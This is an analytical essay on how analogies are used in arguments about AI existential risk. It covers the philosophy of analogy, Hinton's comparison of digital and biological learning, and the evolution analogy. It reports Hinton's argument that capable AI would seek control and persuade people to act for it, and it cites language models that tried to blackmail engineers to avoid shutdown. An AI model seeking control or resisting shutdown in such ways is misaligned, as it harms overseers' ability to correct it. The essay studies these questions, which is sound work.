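# Explaining AI risk by analogy, and whether such explanations change expert opinion

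## What an analogy can and cannot show

Arguments about danger from artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on comparison. Some researchers, company heads and policy analysts think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Others think this is unlikely, or that talking about it is a distraction. Much of what they disagree about lies in the future and can't yet be observed, so people on both sides compare AI to things they already know, such as biological evolution, the brain, nuclear weapons or an ordinary tool. An analogy, as used here, is an inference that because two things are alike in some respects, they are alike in a further one. Researchers have also measured whether hearing arguments about AI risk changes people's beliefs, including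 those of experts. Those arguments often contain analogies but don't consist entirely of them.

One analogy compares a very capable AI system to a second intelligent species. Humans are more capable than chimpanzees, and whether wild chimpanzees survive now depends largely on what humans do. If people build machines more capable than themselves, human survival may likewise depend largely on what those machines do.

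A speaker could use the chimpanzee comparison in three ways. She may have already argued that people could lose control, based on how developers train AI systems and the powers they hand over to them, and want the comparison to make that argument easier to remember. In that case, the argument is just as strong without the chimpanzees. She may instead want a hypothesis to investigate. Does control usually pass to the more capable party, and if so, through which abilities? Or she may offer the comparison as evidence, so that a listener who accepts it should think loss of control more likely than before.

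Many quarrels over AI analogies begin when a speaker means to illustrate and a listener hears evidence. The listener objects that chimpanzees did not design humans, which is true, and which may well damage an inference from chimpanzees to people. It does nothing to an argument that only borrowed the chimpanzees as a picture. The opposite slip happens as well. A speaker under pressure retreats to "it was only an illustration", and when the illustration goes, no argument turns out to be left. (Some writers would rather people stopped using AI analogies altogether.)

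An analogy that suggests a hypothesis can also give some support for it, and the two roles are hard to separate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha distinguishes a heuristic role, in which analogies help people find ideas, from a justificatory role, in which they give reasons to believe them, but he grants that the two overlap in practice. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the breeding of domestic animals and plants, along with what he knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, and those facts provided most of the support. Analogies range from strong to weak. Engineers use a strong one when they predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations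 of the same form govern both. A weak one is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that the other planets might have inhabitants because they, too, orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

### The steps of the inference

An analogical inference uses a familiar thing, the source, to explain a less known thing, the target. The person drawing the inference pairs items in the source with items in the target, which is called the mapping, and then projects a further feature of the source onto the target. If source *S* and target *T* share features *P*, and *S* also has feature *Q*, she can infer plausibly, but never with certainty, that *T* has *Q* or something like it.

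Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out such inferences in two columns in a 1966 book. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest case, a comparison someone might make when wondering whether humans live on the moon. The right-hand column adds her names for the three kinds of row.

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive |
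| has an atmosphere | has no atmosphere | negative |
| has humans | ? | neutral |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of the features not yet known to be similar or different. John Maynard Keynes introduced the terms in 1921. The conclusion projected onto the target always comes from the neutral analogy, so an analogy is useful only while someone doesn't know something about the target.

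Hesse also set conditions for accepting such an argument. The two things must be observably alike in some way, the shared features must be causally connected to the projected one in the source, and the two things must have no known difference in anything essential to that connection. The argument that the moon is inhabited fails badly, because being round has nothing to do with having inhabitants and the moon lacks air, which has a great deal to do with it. Adding that both bodies have gravity, are made of rock and go round the sun would not improve the argument.

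### Which likenesses count

Counting shared properties is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, one may expect a further property of the first to appear in the second with probability 0.9. Bartha objects that nobody knows how to count properties (is "has a moon" one property, or several?), and that the people who list them are partisans, so advocates list similarities and critics list differences. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows how bad the results can be. "Has the same colour as" among swans behaves logically like "is the same length as" among line segments, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to infer that line segments of equal length do too.

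In *Structure-Mapping*, Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed that people interpret an analogy by carrying over the relations between objects and dropping the objects' own attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but their shapes don't affect how good the analogy is. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 is closer to 2 than to 200.

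Gentner's systematicity principle is that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, over isolated ones. When people compare the atom to the solar system, they carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" to the nucleus and electron, because mass helps explain which body revolves around the other. They don't carry over "the sun is hotter than the planet", which has the same grammatical form, because temperature doesn't help explain the orbit.

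Gentner's account answers one weak objection to analogies about AI. The fact that computers are made of silicon and chimpanzees of flesh counts against the species comparison only if something in the relation between capability and control depends on the material. But the account is mainly about how people read analogies, and a well-connected analogy can still mislead. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults judge analogies to be sounder when the things compared share systematic relations, which leaves open whether those judgements are right. Bartha gives a case where such a judgement would be wrong. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does, since it is colder. Yet cold hinders life, and the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was probably a better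 place for it, so the closer match makes the argument weaker.

People are also unlikely to choose their comparisons by underlying structure. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes a study by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a new situation that was analogous to a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Expertise in a domain helps people retrieve these deeper matches. Still, a comparison that comes to mind at the word "robot" may reflect how robots look in films more than how AI systems behave. Gentner advises checking each inference drawn from an analogy against what is known about the target.

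Bartha's test works backwards from the conclusion. An analogy passes only if the source has a clear connection between the shared features and the projected one, and there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In his geometrical example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but the only differences that matter are those that would make the proof about rectangles fail when extended to three dimensions.

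An analogy can make an idea worth testing if the known similarities correlate strongly with the predicted one, even without proof or a known causal link between them. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those similarities and this one, but he asked for an experiment to test it.

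Someone who offers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as evidence therefore needs to explain why greater capability gave humans control over chimpanzees, and give some reason to think AI systems would have the same advantage. A critic needs to find a difference that breaks the connection between capability and control, and a striking difference may not do that. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, and the philosopher John Norton thinks nobody will, because each inference is justified by some fact specific to the two things compared.

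### Sound and light

The comparison between sound and light shows that an analogy can hold in some respects and fail in others. Loudness corresponds to brightness, pitch to colour, and an echo to a reflection. People noticed the likeness between echoes and reflections long before anyone had a detailed theory of sound or light. The later theories turned out to share mathematical structure too, with pitch and colour in corresponding positions.

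In the nineteenth century some physicists pushed the analogy further. A heated gas gives off light only at particular frequencies, which appear as separate bright lines when a prism spreads the light out. These physicists supposed that atoms or molecules produced the lines much as tuning forks produce notes, so they searched the spectra for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator, an idealised vibrating body. The search shaped research for years, but it was misguided, and quantum theory eventually explained atomic spectra in an entirely different way.

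The analogy between sound and light was respected because both travel and reflect as waves. The new conclusion was about how atoms emit light, and nobody yet knew whether the analogy held there. Similarities in reflection are not evidence about emission, but they made the comparison of atoms to tuning forks seem better supported than it was.

The failed search was still useful, since physicists made discoveries against the expectations the analogy had set. Bartha warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers gather only data that fit it.

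### Credence and evidence

We need a way to measure belief to tell whether an analogy changed it. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. For example, someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 50% in rain. How far evidence should change a credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

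In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which observers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tail had a high likelihood ratio because it was much more likely with a drug that acted like morphine than with one that did not. If he had noticed only that both drugs came as powders, the ratio would have been close to 1, because many powders don't relieve pain.

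The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chemist starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her new odds are 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. If the ratio were 1, her credence would stay at 10%, however vivid the evidence.

Analogies don't fit this scheme well. A mouse's tail is a new observation, but an AI researcher who hears the chimpanzee comparison already knew about chimpanzees. She has learned no new fact, so on the standard account her credence should not change. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, argued that a person who follows a rule that raises credences without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose her money.

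Bartha describes several ways around this problem. An analogy may help a person set a starting credence for a hypothesis so new that she has none, or give her reason to treat it as worth testing rather than merely possible. Some Bayesians (people who model belief with probabilities) also allow a person to revise her starting credences on reflection, without a fixed rule. An archaeologist does something similar when she realizes that old finds bear on a new question. This kind of revision seems the natural way to describe an expert who changes her mind after hearing familiar facts arranged in a new way. But allowing the revision doesn't show that she revised in the right direction or by a sensible amount.

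### Which experts

"Expert opinion" on AI risk may mean the opinion of machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers or trained forecasters. Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data, and they know in detail how training works and where it goes wrong. Many have never had reason to study the arguments about loss of control. AI safety researchers have studied those arguments closely, but people who already worry about AI are presumably more likely to choose that career, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. Trained forecasters may know little about either subject, but they have practice in attaching probabilities to events and a habit of asking how often similar predictions came true. The best of them, superforecasters, are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Their accuracy on questions that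 resolve within a year or two may not carry over to a question about the end of the century.

In this debate, a domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of AI or of catastrophic risk, which includes both engineers and safety researchers. Organisers of surveys and forecasting studies define experts differently, so a claim about what "experts think" means little unless readers know whom the organisers invited.

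Analogies are especially hard to evaluate because they depend on claims about two subjects. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether an AI system has the feature that a comparison attributes to it, but if the comparison is with evolution or the behaviour of apes, it takes a biologist to judge the other half. The researcher may accept a false account of evolution as readily as a lay reader would, and the biologist may do the same with a false account of AI.

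Even the word "AI" means different things in different professions. Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers tend to prefer definitions based on technical function, while policymakers more often use ones based on human-like performance, which may draw their attention to future threats. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and policy, reports this in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that contains the most complete list of AI comparisons among the works discussed here.

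### Fifty-five comparisons

Maas catalogues 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI. He sorts them by the aspect of AI they pick out and notes what each tends to bring to a policymaker's attention. A small selection gives the flavour:

| Aspect of AI | Comparison | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | black box | opacity, loss of human understanding |
| What it is | alien | inhumanity, deception |
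| How it works | evolutionary process | novel and unpredictable results |
| How it works | pattern-matcher ("autocomplete on steroids") | mimicry without true understanding |
| How people relate to it | tool | reliability and engineering |
| How people relate to it | animal | legal liability, protection from abuse |
| What people use it for | strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | races between states, proliferation |
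| What people use it for | the new electricity | spread across industries, inequality |
| What side-effects it has | societal pollutant | damage to the quality of online information |

The count is generous because Maas treats "analogy" and "metaphor" as near-synonyms, and some of his entries, such as "labor substitute" or "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", are plain descriptions or claims, with no source from which to infer anything. The entries also have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out that "black box" suggests something nobody can understand, while "organism" suggests something whose development and workings can be studied and explained.

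Ordinary people have many metaphors of their own for AI. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that collected more than 12,000 of them from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months. Oster, McCaleb and Mishra arranged AI metaphors on a scale from tool to organism to human to mythical being.

Many of these comparisons serve purposes other than prediction. In the copyright suits against the makers of AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs collage tools, which cut up and reassemble stored copies of other people's pictures. Some of their opponents compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A court would apply different law depending on which comparison it accepted. Courts must treat relevantly similar cases alike, so likeness to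 an earlier case is itself a reason for a decision. But not every similarity is relevant. After the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable in 1932 for a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, an English court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. The principle did not apply to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane, whereas the drinker could not examine the bottle.

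Maas writes that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a comparison meant to direct attention, and experimenters have tested whether changing the metaphor changes which policies people favour. But Maas's view is too lenient for a comparison offered as evidence. The collage comparison, for instance, relies on the factual claim that the model stores compressed copies of its training pictures, and critics of the lawsuits say that current models don't do this.

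Dozens of analogies for AI are in circulation, so speakers can find one that ends in disaster or one that ends in a useful appliance, depending on whether they fear AI. They could do so whether or not the danger is real, so the existence of a fitting analogy is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Any evidential weight has to come from the particular connection that the analogy claims between source and target.

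## Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of digital and biological learning

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has worked since 1972 on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. In 2023 he began to warn in public that AI might take control from people. His main argument compares how brains and digital computers learn. Both brains and neural networks store what they learn in connection strengths, but Hinton's conclusion, unlike that of the comparison with chimpanzees, rests on a difference between the two. A network's connection strengths still work when copied to another machine, while one person's would be useless in another person's brain. Hinton thinks this difference favours computers, so pointing out that computers aren't brains is no objection to his argument.

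Hinton (2023) argued in the abstract of an MIT lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, that digital systems are probably far better than people at acquiring knowledge. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different machines. Copies of the model can study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, the adjustable numbers that store a network's knowledge. People can't do this, so they have to teach one another, which is slow. Hinton concluded that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that if one ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it.

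### Mortal computation

Engineers designed digital computers to follow instructions exactly. Every machine has to run the same program in the same way, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. In return, the software doesn't depend on any particular machine. If a computer holding a trained network is destroyed, another can load a copy of the weights and run the same network.

Hinton's abstract considers giving this up. A computer that learns what to do doesn't need anyone to spell out its behaviour in advance, so it could use low-power analog circuits, in which quantities such as voltage vary continuously and no two components behave quite alike. Its learning procedure would make use of the quirks of its own parts without having a good model of them. What it learned would then fit only that one piece of hardware, and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this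 mortal computation, a term he had used in a 2022 paper, and he thinks brains work this way. Notes on one of his talks at Stellar Moments list what the brain gets in exchange for mortality: it runs on little energy, and it can grow instead of coming from a precision factory. (Digital weights are "immortal" only in the sense that they last as long as someone keeps the file and a machine that can run it.)

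Nobody could average two brains, as a simple example shows. Suppose two networks have each learned to recognise birds. In one, unit 1 responds to beaks and unit 2 to eyes, and in the other it's the reverse. Both networks work well, but if someone averages their weights connection by connection, each unit becomes half a beak detector and half an eye detector, and the result may recognise nothing. Averaging works reliably when the networks started out identical and have stayed close to each other since, but two brains never start out identical.

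A mortal computer can learn from an older one by adjusting itself until it produces similar outputs, and Hinton thinks human education amounts to the same thing. The equivalent for neural networks is distillation. *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware* (2019), a survey of ways to make networks smaller, describes it as training a simple "student" network on the outputs of larger "teachers", and lists work by Hinton and colleagues among the earliest examples. A network's output can contain more than a single answer. For a photograph of a husky, the teacher might give 70% to "husky", 29% to "wolf" and 1% to everything else, so the student also learns that huskies look like wolves. A human pupil usually gets only the teacher's words and has to infer from them what the teacher understands.

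Digital systems also need distillation when they differ in design. A network with a trillion weights can't average them with those of a network a tenth the size, or with those of a rival company's model that has the same number of weights but learned separately. Retellings of the argument can easily omit this limit. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 radio programme, the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman says that when an AI learns something, it can download the information for another AI to upload. Hinton's own example in the programme is narrower. He describes how a single model can learn in many places at once through 10,000 copies of one network, not how machines in general could share knowledge.

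### How the copies pool what they learn

The copies share changes to their weights. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview with Mounk, Hinton explains how a single network arrives at these changes, using the example of a network learning to tell birds from other things. Shown a picture of a bird, the network might give a 55% chance that it's a bird. One could improve it by nudging a single weight, running a few hundred pictures through the network, keeping the nudge if the answers got better, and moving on to the next weight. With a billion weights, this would be hopelessly slow. Backpropagation instead sends the error backwards through the network and works out, for every weight at once, whether to raise or lower it. These results together form the gradient. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by very small steps in the direction that reduces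 error. A good step raises the 55% to something like 55.001%.

If *K* copies of the network each look at different data, they can take a step together:

w ← w − η (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

Here *w* is the full list of weights, which is the same for every copy before the step, and *K* is the number of copies. Copy *k* computes the gradient *gₖ* from its own data. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the error would rise if that weight rose. Σₖ adds the copies' gradients together, and dividing by *K* gives their average. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size, and the minus sign moves the weights towards less error. The arrow means that every copy replaces its old weights with the result.

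Suppose two copies of a network each have a single weight of 0.50 and a learning rate of 0.1. The first copy computes a gradient of 2 and the second a gradient of −1. On its own, the first would lower its weight to 0.30 and the second would raise its weight to 0.60. Instead, they average their gradients to get 0.5, and both move to 0.45. Because the copies remain identical, they can repeat the procedure with new data.

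If each copy reads the same amount of data, the average gradient equals the gradient a single machine would compute from all the data combined. So one copy could eventually learn anything that 10,000 copies learn this way, but the 10,000 copies learn it much sooner. If the work divided perfectly, a month of training on 10,000 machines would take one machine more than 800 years. This speedup is why Hinton can say in his abstract that chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person.

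Hinton sometimes illustrates the idea with a university. According to Stellar Moments' notes on another talk, he described a thousand students who each take one of a thousand courses and keep sharing their weights, so that after a few years every student knows the content of all thousand courses. The analogy gets the outcome right but omits a drawback of averaging. If only one student in a thousand has seen a lesson, the lesson changes the shared weights a thousandth as much as it would have changed hers alone. Engineers can raise the learning rate to compensate, but training becomes unstable if they raise it too far.

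### Counting the bits

Hinton often expresses the advantage as a comparison of bandwidth, the amount of information that passes from one learner to another. Take a network with a trillion weights, and suppose that the computers store each weight change as a 16-bit number, which is a common format. One exchange is then

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits,

or about two terabytes. For people, TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, attributes to him an estimate of about 100 bits for a sentence. The figure is plausible. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, which gives about 100 bits for a sentence of 100 letters. On these numbers, one exchange between copies involves as many bits as 160 billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without ever stopping, would need about 25,000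 years.

That ratio changes from one telling to the next and should not be treated as a measurement. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes a podcast in which Hinton puts an exchange between copies with a trillion connections at "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per connection. Stellar Moments reports him comparing a billion bits with 100, a factor of ten million, while the notes on the university example give "billions of times". The ratio depends on the assumed size of the network and the number of bits per weight, but every version gives computers a large advantage.

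A larger problem is that the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much knowledge is gained. If the engineers switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the copies would send twice as many bits and learn almost nothing extra. If all the copies had read the same page, they would send each other identical gradients and learn nothing from one another. But a very short sentence can be very useful to someone who already knows enough to use it, such as a driver who hears that the next bridge is down.

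The text that a copy reads also limits how much new information it can share in an exchange. The copy computes its gradient from that text and from the weights, which all the other copies already have, so the gradient can't give them more new information than the text contains. If each copy reads 50,000 sentences before an exchange, at 100 bits a sentence, that is 5 million bits. So of the 16 trillion bits that the copy sends, the equivalent of at most 5 million can be new to the others, or about one in three million.

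In that case, sending the other copies the text would take far less traffic than sending the weight changes, but each copy would then have to study it. When one copy has worked out how the weights should change, the others can apply the change without repeating the work. People have had cheap ways to send each other text for centuries, but someone who receives a physics textbook still has to learn physics. I think the saved study is a better way to put Hinton's point than the ratio of bits, and it's nearly as impressive.

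### Where people still learn better

Hinton also compares the size of the two systems. In an interview with the broadcaster Scott Pelley, quoted in Digital Scholarship, he says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more than any person. This suggests to him that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

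The inference is weak as it stands, because the chatbot has also read far more than a person has. In the interview with Mounk, Hinton says that a person lives for about two billion seconds and has a few billion experiences, while a large language model learns from trillions of examples. The model therefore gets at least one example for each connection, and the brain gets a few for every 100,000. A learner that has seen a thousand times as much may well know more facts even if it learns less from each example. Hinton concludes that brains and networks are solving somewhat different problems, since brains have many connections and little experience, while networks have fewer connections and far more experience. He calls it a huge open question how similar their learning is, because nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen. The brain might have a method that learns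 faster from limited data than backpropagation does.

So the comparison supports a claim about how much digital networks can know better than a claim about how well they learn. The difference matters when data is scarce. A thousand copies of a network can read different texts and share what they learn, but they would have little to share about a disease with twelve known cases, and no experience to share of a war that hasn't happened.

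Hinton answers that machines can make their own data. Programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, improve by playing against themselves. One network judges positions, another suggests moves, and the program plays out the likely consequences. When a promising move keeps leading to defeat, training corrects the network that suggested it. Hinton expects language models to improve in a similar way, by using reasoning to find beliefs that contradict each other. He says this works very well in closed worlds, including mathematics. In other areas, a program may have no rules for determining when it has lost.

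Adding copies also brings diminishing returns. Because each copy sees a limited sample of data, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the direction that would reduce error over all the data. If the samples are independent, averaging the gradients of *K* copies divides the noise by the square root of *K*, so 100 copies cut it to a tenth and 10,000 cut it to a hundredth. Once the noise is small, more copies barely change the average. The network still has to take many small steps in sequence, because each gradient depends on the weights that the last step produced.

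Work on distributed training has meanwhile made the bandwidth figures look less important. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which copies train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their changes. With eight groups of machines, it did as well as training that synchronised at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Follow-up work in 2025 found that the method still worked as models grew. This makes pooling more practical, since the machines no longer need to share a building or a very fast network. But because copies can learn as much while sending far fewer bits, the number of bits they send is not a good measure of what they learn.

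A more basic limit is that most deployed models don't learn from their conversations. Developers train a model, fix its weights and then run many copies, so what one copy works out with a user doesn't reach the others through their weights. The developer may use some of those conversations in later training, so the lesson can still reach every copy of the next model, but this takes longer than Hinton's description suggests. Some products save written notes about earlier conversations and show them to the model again, which passes on information through text, much as a person's diary does.

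Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), mainly complains about this limit. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports him as saying that most machine learning today transfers existing human knowledge to "static, non-learning AI". He wants systems that learn continually from experience. The main difficulty is that a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. If researchers solve this problem, Hinton's comparison will become considerably stronger, because copies of a model could share what each one learns while in use. For now, the comparison is a better description of how companies build a model than of what the model does afterwards.

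### From knowing more to taking control

If Hinton is right about copying, digital systems can acquire knowledge faster than people and share it without teaching. But this ability alone gives a system no reason to take control of anything, since a network could know a great deal and still only answer questions.

In the WNYC Studios programme, Rothman asked Hinton why such systems would decide to take over. Hinton first repeated a senior European official's reply, roughly "why wouldn't they?", and later gave an argument. He argued that a system needs goals to be useful and must be able to create sub-goals to be effective, just as a traveller who wants to fly home must first get to an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will discover that control is worth having, and people who might interfere will be in its way. Disconnecting the system from machinery wouldn't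 help, because it could persuade people to act for it. Hinton distinguishes this risk from the danger that a bad ruler gives a weapon a bad goal, which has different solutions.

None of these premises involves weight sharing. A mortal analog machine would raise the same worry if it had its own goals and were clever enough. Copying matters somewhat to the last step, because turning off one computer doesn't remove a model that also runs on others. But whether an AI system will have goals in the relevant sense, and whether people can shape them, are separate questions that need their own evidence.

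Hinton has described the source of the danger in several ways. In a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said that engineers would have to build some self-preservation into an intelligent robot so that it didn't damage itself, and that this could be a first step toward it having desires of its own. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him saying in a Shanghai speech that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. The contrast with biology that makes digital systems look more capable also makes them look less dangerous in one respect. In his 2023 abstract, Hinton wrote that because they're immortal and didn't evolve, they should be less prone to religion and wars.

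Sutton expects a great deal from machine learning but doesn't share the fear. He gave his talk on continual learning at a conference in Shanghai in September 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that in the same speech he called fear of AI exaggerated and blamed organisations and people who benefit from it. That accusation isn't an argument against Hinton's premises. Sutton is asking for the kind of learning that would extend the digital advantage, so it is hard to attribute his calm to a belief that machines will stop improving.

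### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he left Google at the end of April 2023 because he was old, and used the opportunity to warn about AI. Newspapers often reported that he left in order to give the warning. He concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers and many were dismissing this one as science fiction. He was soon presenting the comparison in public. The abstract for his Cambridge lecture on 25 May, in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), opens with the same contrast between digital and analog computers.

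Hinton gave WNYC Studios two reasons that year. He said he had very recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as people, and that they could share knowledge among themselves much better than people can. According to Rothman, he had earlier thought machines might need another hundred years to reach this level. He has also credited a Toronto colleague, Roger Grosse, with convincing him that the risks needed more attention.

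The facts about copying were known before the new chatbots of 2023. Engineers had been averaging gradients across machines for years, including on a very large scale at Google, where Hinton had worked half-time since 2013. If he had changed his mind because of the argument alone, he could have done so much earlier. But the chatbots alone only showed him that something was working unexpectedly well. The copying argument gave him an explanation of why, and a reason to expect that the brain would not catch up. The new systems probably made an old technical fact look important, in which case their effects on his opinion can't be cleanly separated.

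Hinton's later accounts are simpler. In an undated podcast that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes, he says he had always believed that making digital AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he "suddenly realized" that it had something much better. This version gives a single moment and a single cause for his change of mind. It may be true, but it's weak evidence of what convinced him. People's later beliefs shape their memories, and someone who has explained an argument to hundreds of audiences will find it easy to remember that argument as what convinced him. An argument is also a better reason to give in public than surprise at a chatbot, because the audience can check it. There is no way to test whether the chatbots would have changed his mind in 2023 without the argument.

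Hinton's own views about memory support this caution. According to the TeamDay notes, he cites John Dean, a Watergate witness who tried to tell the truth and got the gist right but was wrong about huge numbers of details. On Hinton's account, people build a memory when they need it, using everything they have learned since the event. He similarly told Rothman that a writer can make up a story afterwards about why they chose a word, and that the story will contain some of the truth but not all of it. Hinton's statements from the spring of 2023 are therefore more reliable than those from 2025 or 2026, though even the early ones came after he had changed his mind.

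Hinton's level of worry has changed while his argument has stayed the same. The profile that accompanies the CEOInterviews quotation reports that he has become more optimistic than he was a year or two earlier about designing AI systems that care about people. Copies of a digital model still average their weight changes as before, so whatever made him more hopeful must concern goals and control, which the comparison with brains doesn't settle.

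### Bengio, Hofstadter and LeCun

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. All three are experts on weight sharing, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time as Hinton. In essays on his website in 2023, he traced the change to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had known the arguments about loss of control for years but had assumed that human-level AI was at least decades away, and the new systems persuaded him that it might be much closer. He also uses a version of Hinton's comparison, citing the speed at which computers can communicate with each other as one reason a machine that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people. But he uses it to argue for taking the risk seriously, and he attributes his own change of mind much more to what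 chatbots could suddenly do.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long been sceptical that programs of this kind could think. In a podcast interview in the summer of 2023, he said his beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take a very long time to rival human thought, but they had mastered chess, Go and fluent language much sooner. He was particularly troubled that a language model could write so well while passing signals in one direction through its layers, because he had thought loops were essential to a mind. These reasons concern performance and the speed of progress, and don't obviously draw on Hinton's account of copies that pool their weight changes.

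Three prominent people changed their minds within months of each other, and all three mentioned the new chatbots when explaining why. The copying argument is central only to Hinton's account. This is some evidence that the chatbots influenced them more than the argument did, although three famous cases are a poor sample, since people who saw the same systems and felt no alarm had less reason to give interviews about it.

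LeCun saw the same systems and wasn't persuaded. According to Hinton's account to the University of Edinburgh, LeCun thinks superintelligent AI won't be a problem because people will build it and so can make it do what they want. LeCun had defended part of this view before the chatbots appeared, in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that evolution gave humans and other social animals a drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't bring such a drive with it. LeCun also doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence. He could hold both opinions and still accept the arithmetic about weight sharing.

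Hinton's sub-goal argument is a reply to the point about domination, because a system with no inherited desire for control might still seek it as a means to some other end. To answer this, LeCun would have to argue that designers can limit what a system does in pursuit of its goals. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewers that much depends on what it is to be a being, and on whether a superintelligent one could want only what less intelligent beings want. He thought keeping such systems under control was "improbable, but maybe possible".

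More recently, Hinton has turned to a different kind of evidence. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his conference sessions, reports that he disputed LeCun's optimism by citing language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. People can disagree about how much such tests reveal about future systems, but the tests at least concern what AI systems try to do, which is what he and LeCun disagree about.

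## The comparison between evolution and AI training

The best-known argument about what AI systems will try to do compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who want sweet food and sex, and many of them use contraception. A system repeatedly adjusted to do better by one measure may therefore end up pursuing something else. If that is true of AI, people could build a machine and still fail to give it the goals they intended, a possibility LeCun discounts.

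### What natural selection favoured

Biologists measure success under natural selection by inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It counts the offspring an organism produces through its own efforts, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, with less weight for more distant relatives. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a gene for helping:

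r × b > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains. Relatedness, *r*, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that leads a bird to give up one chick so that her sister can raise three more will tend to spread, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. If she did the same for a cousin, the product would be only 3/8, and the gene would tend to die out.

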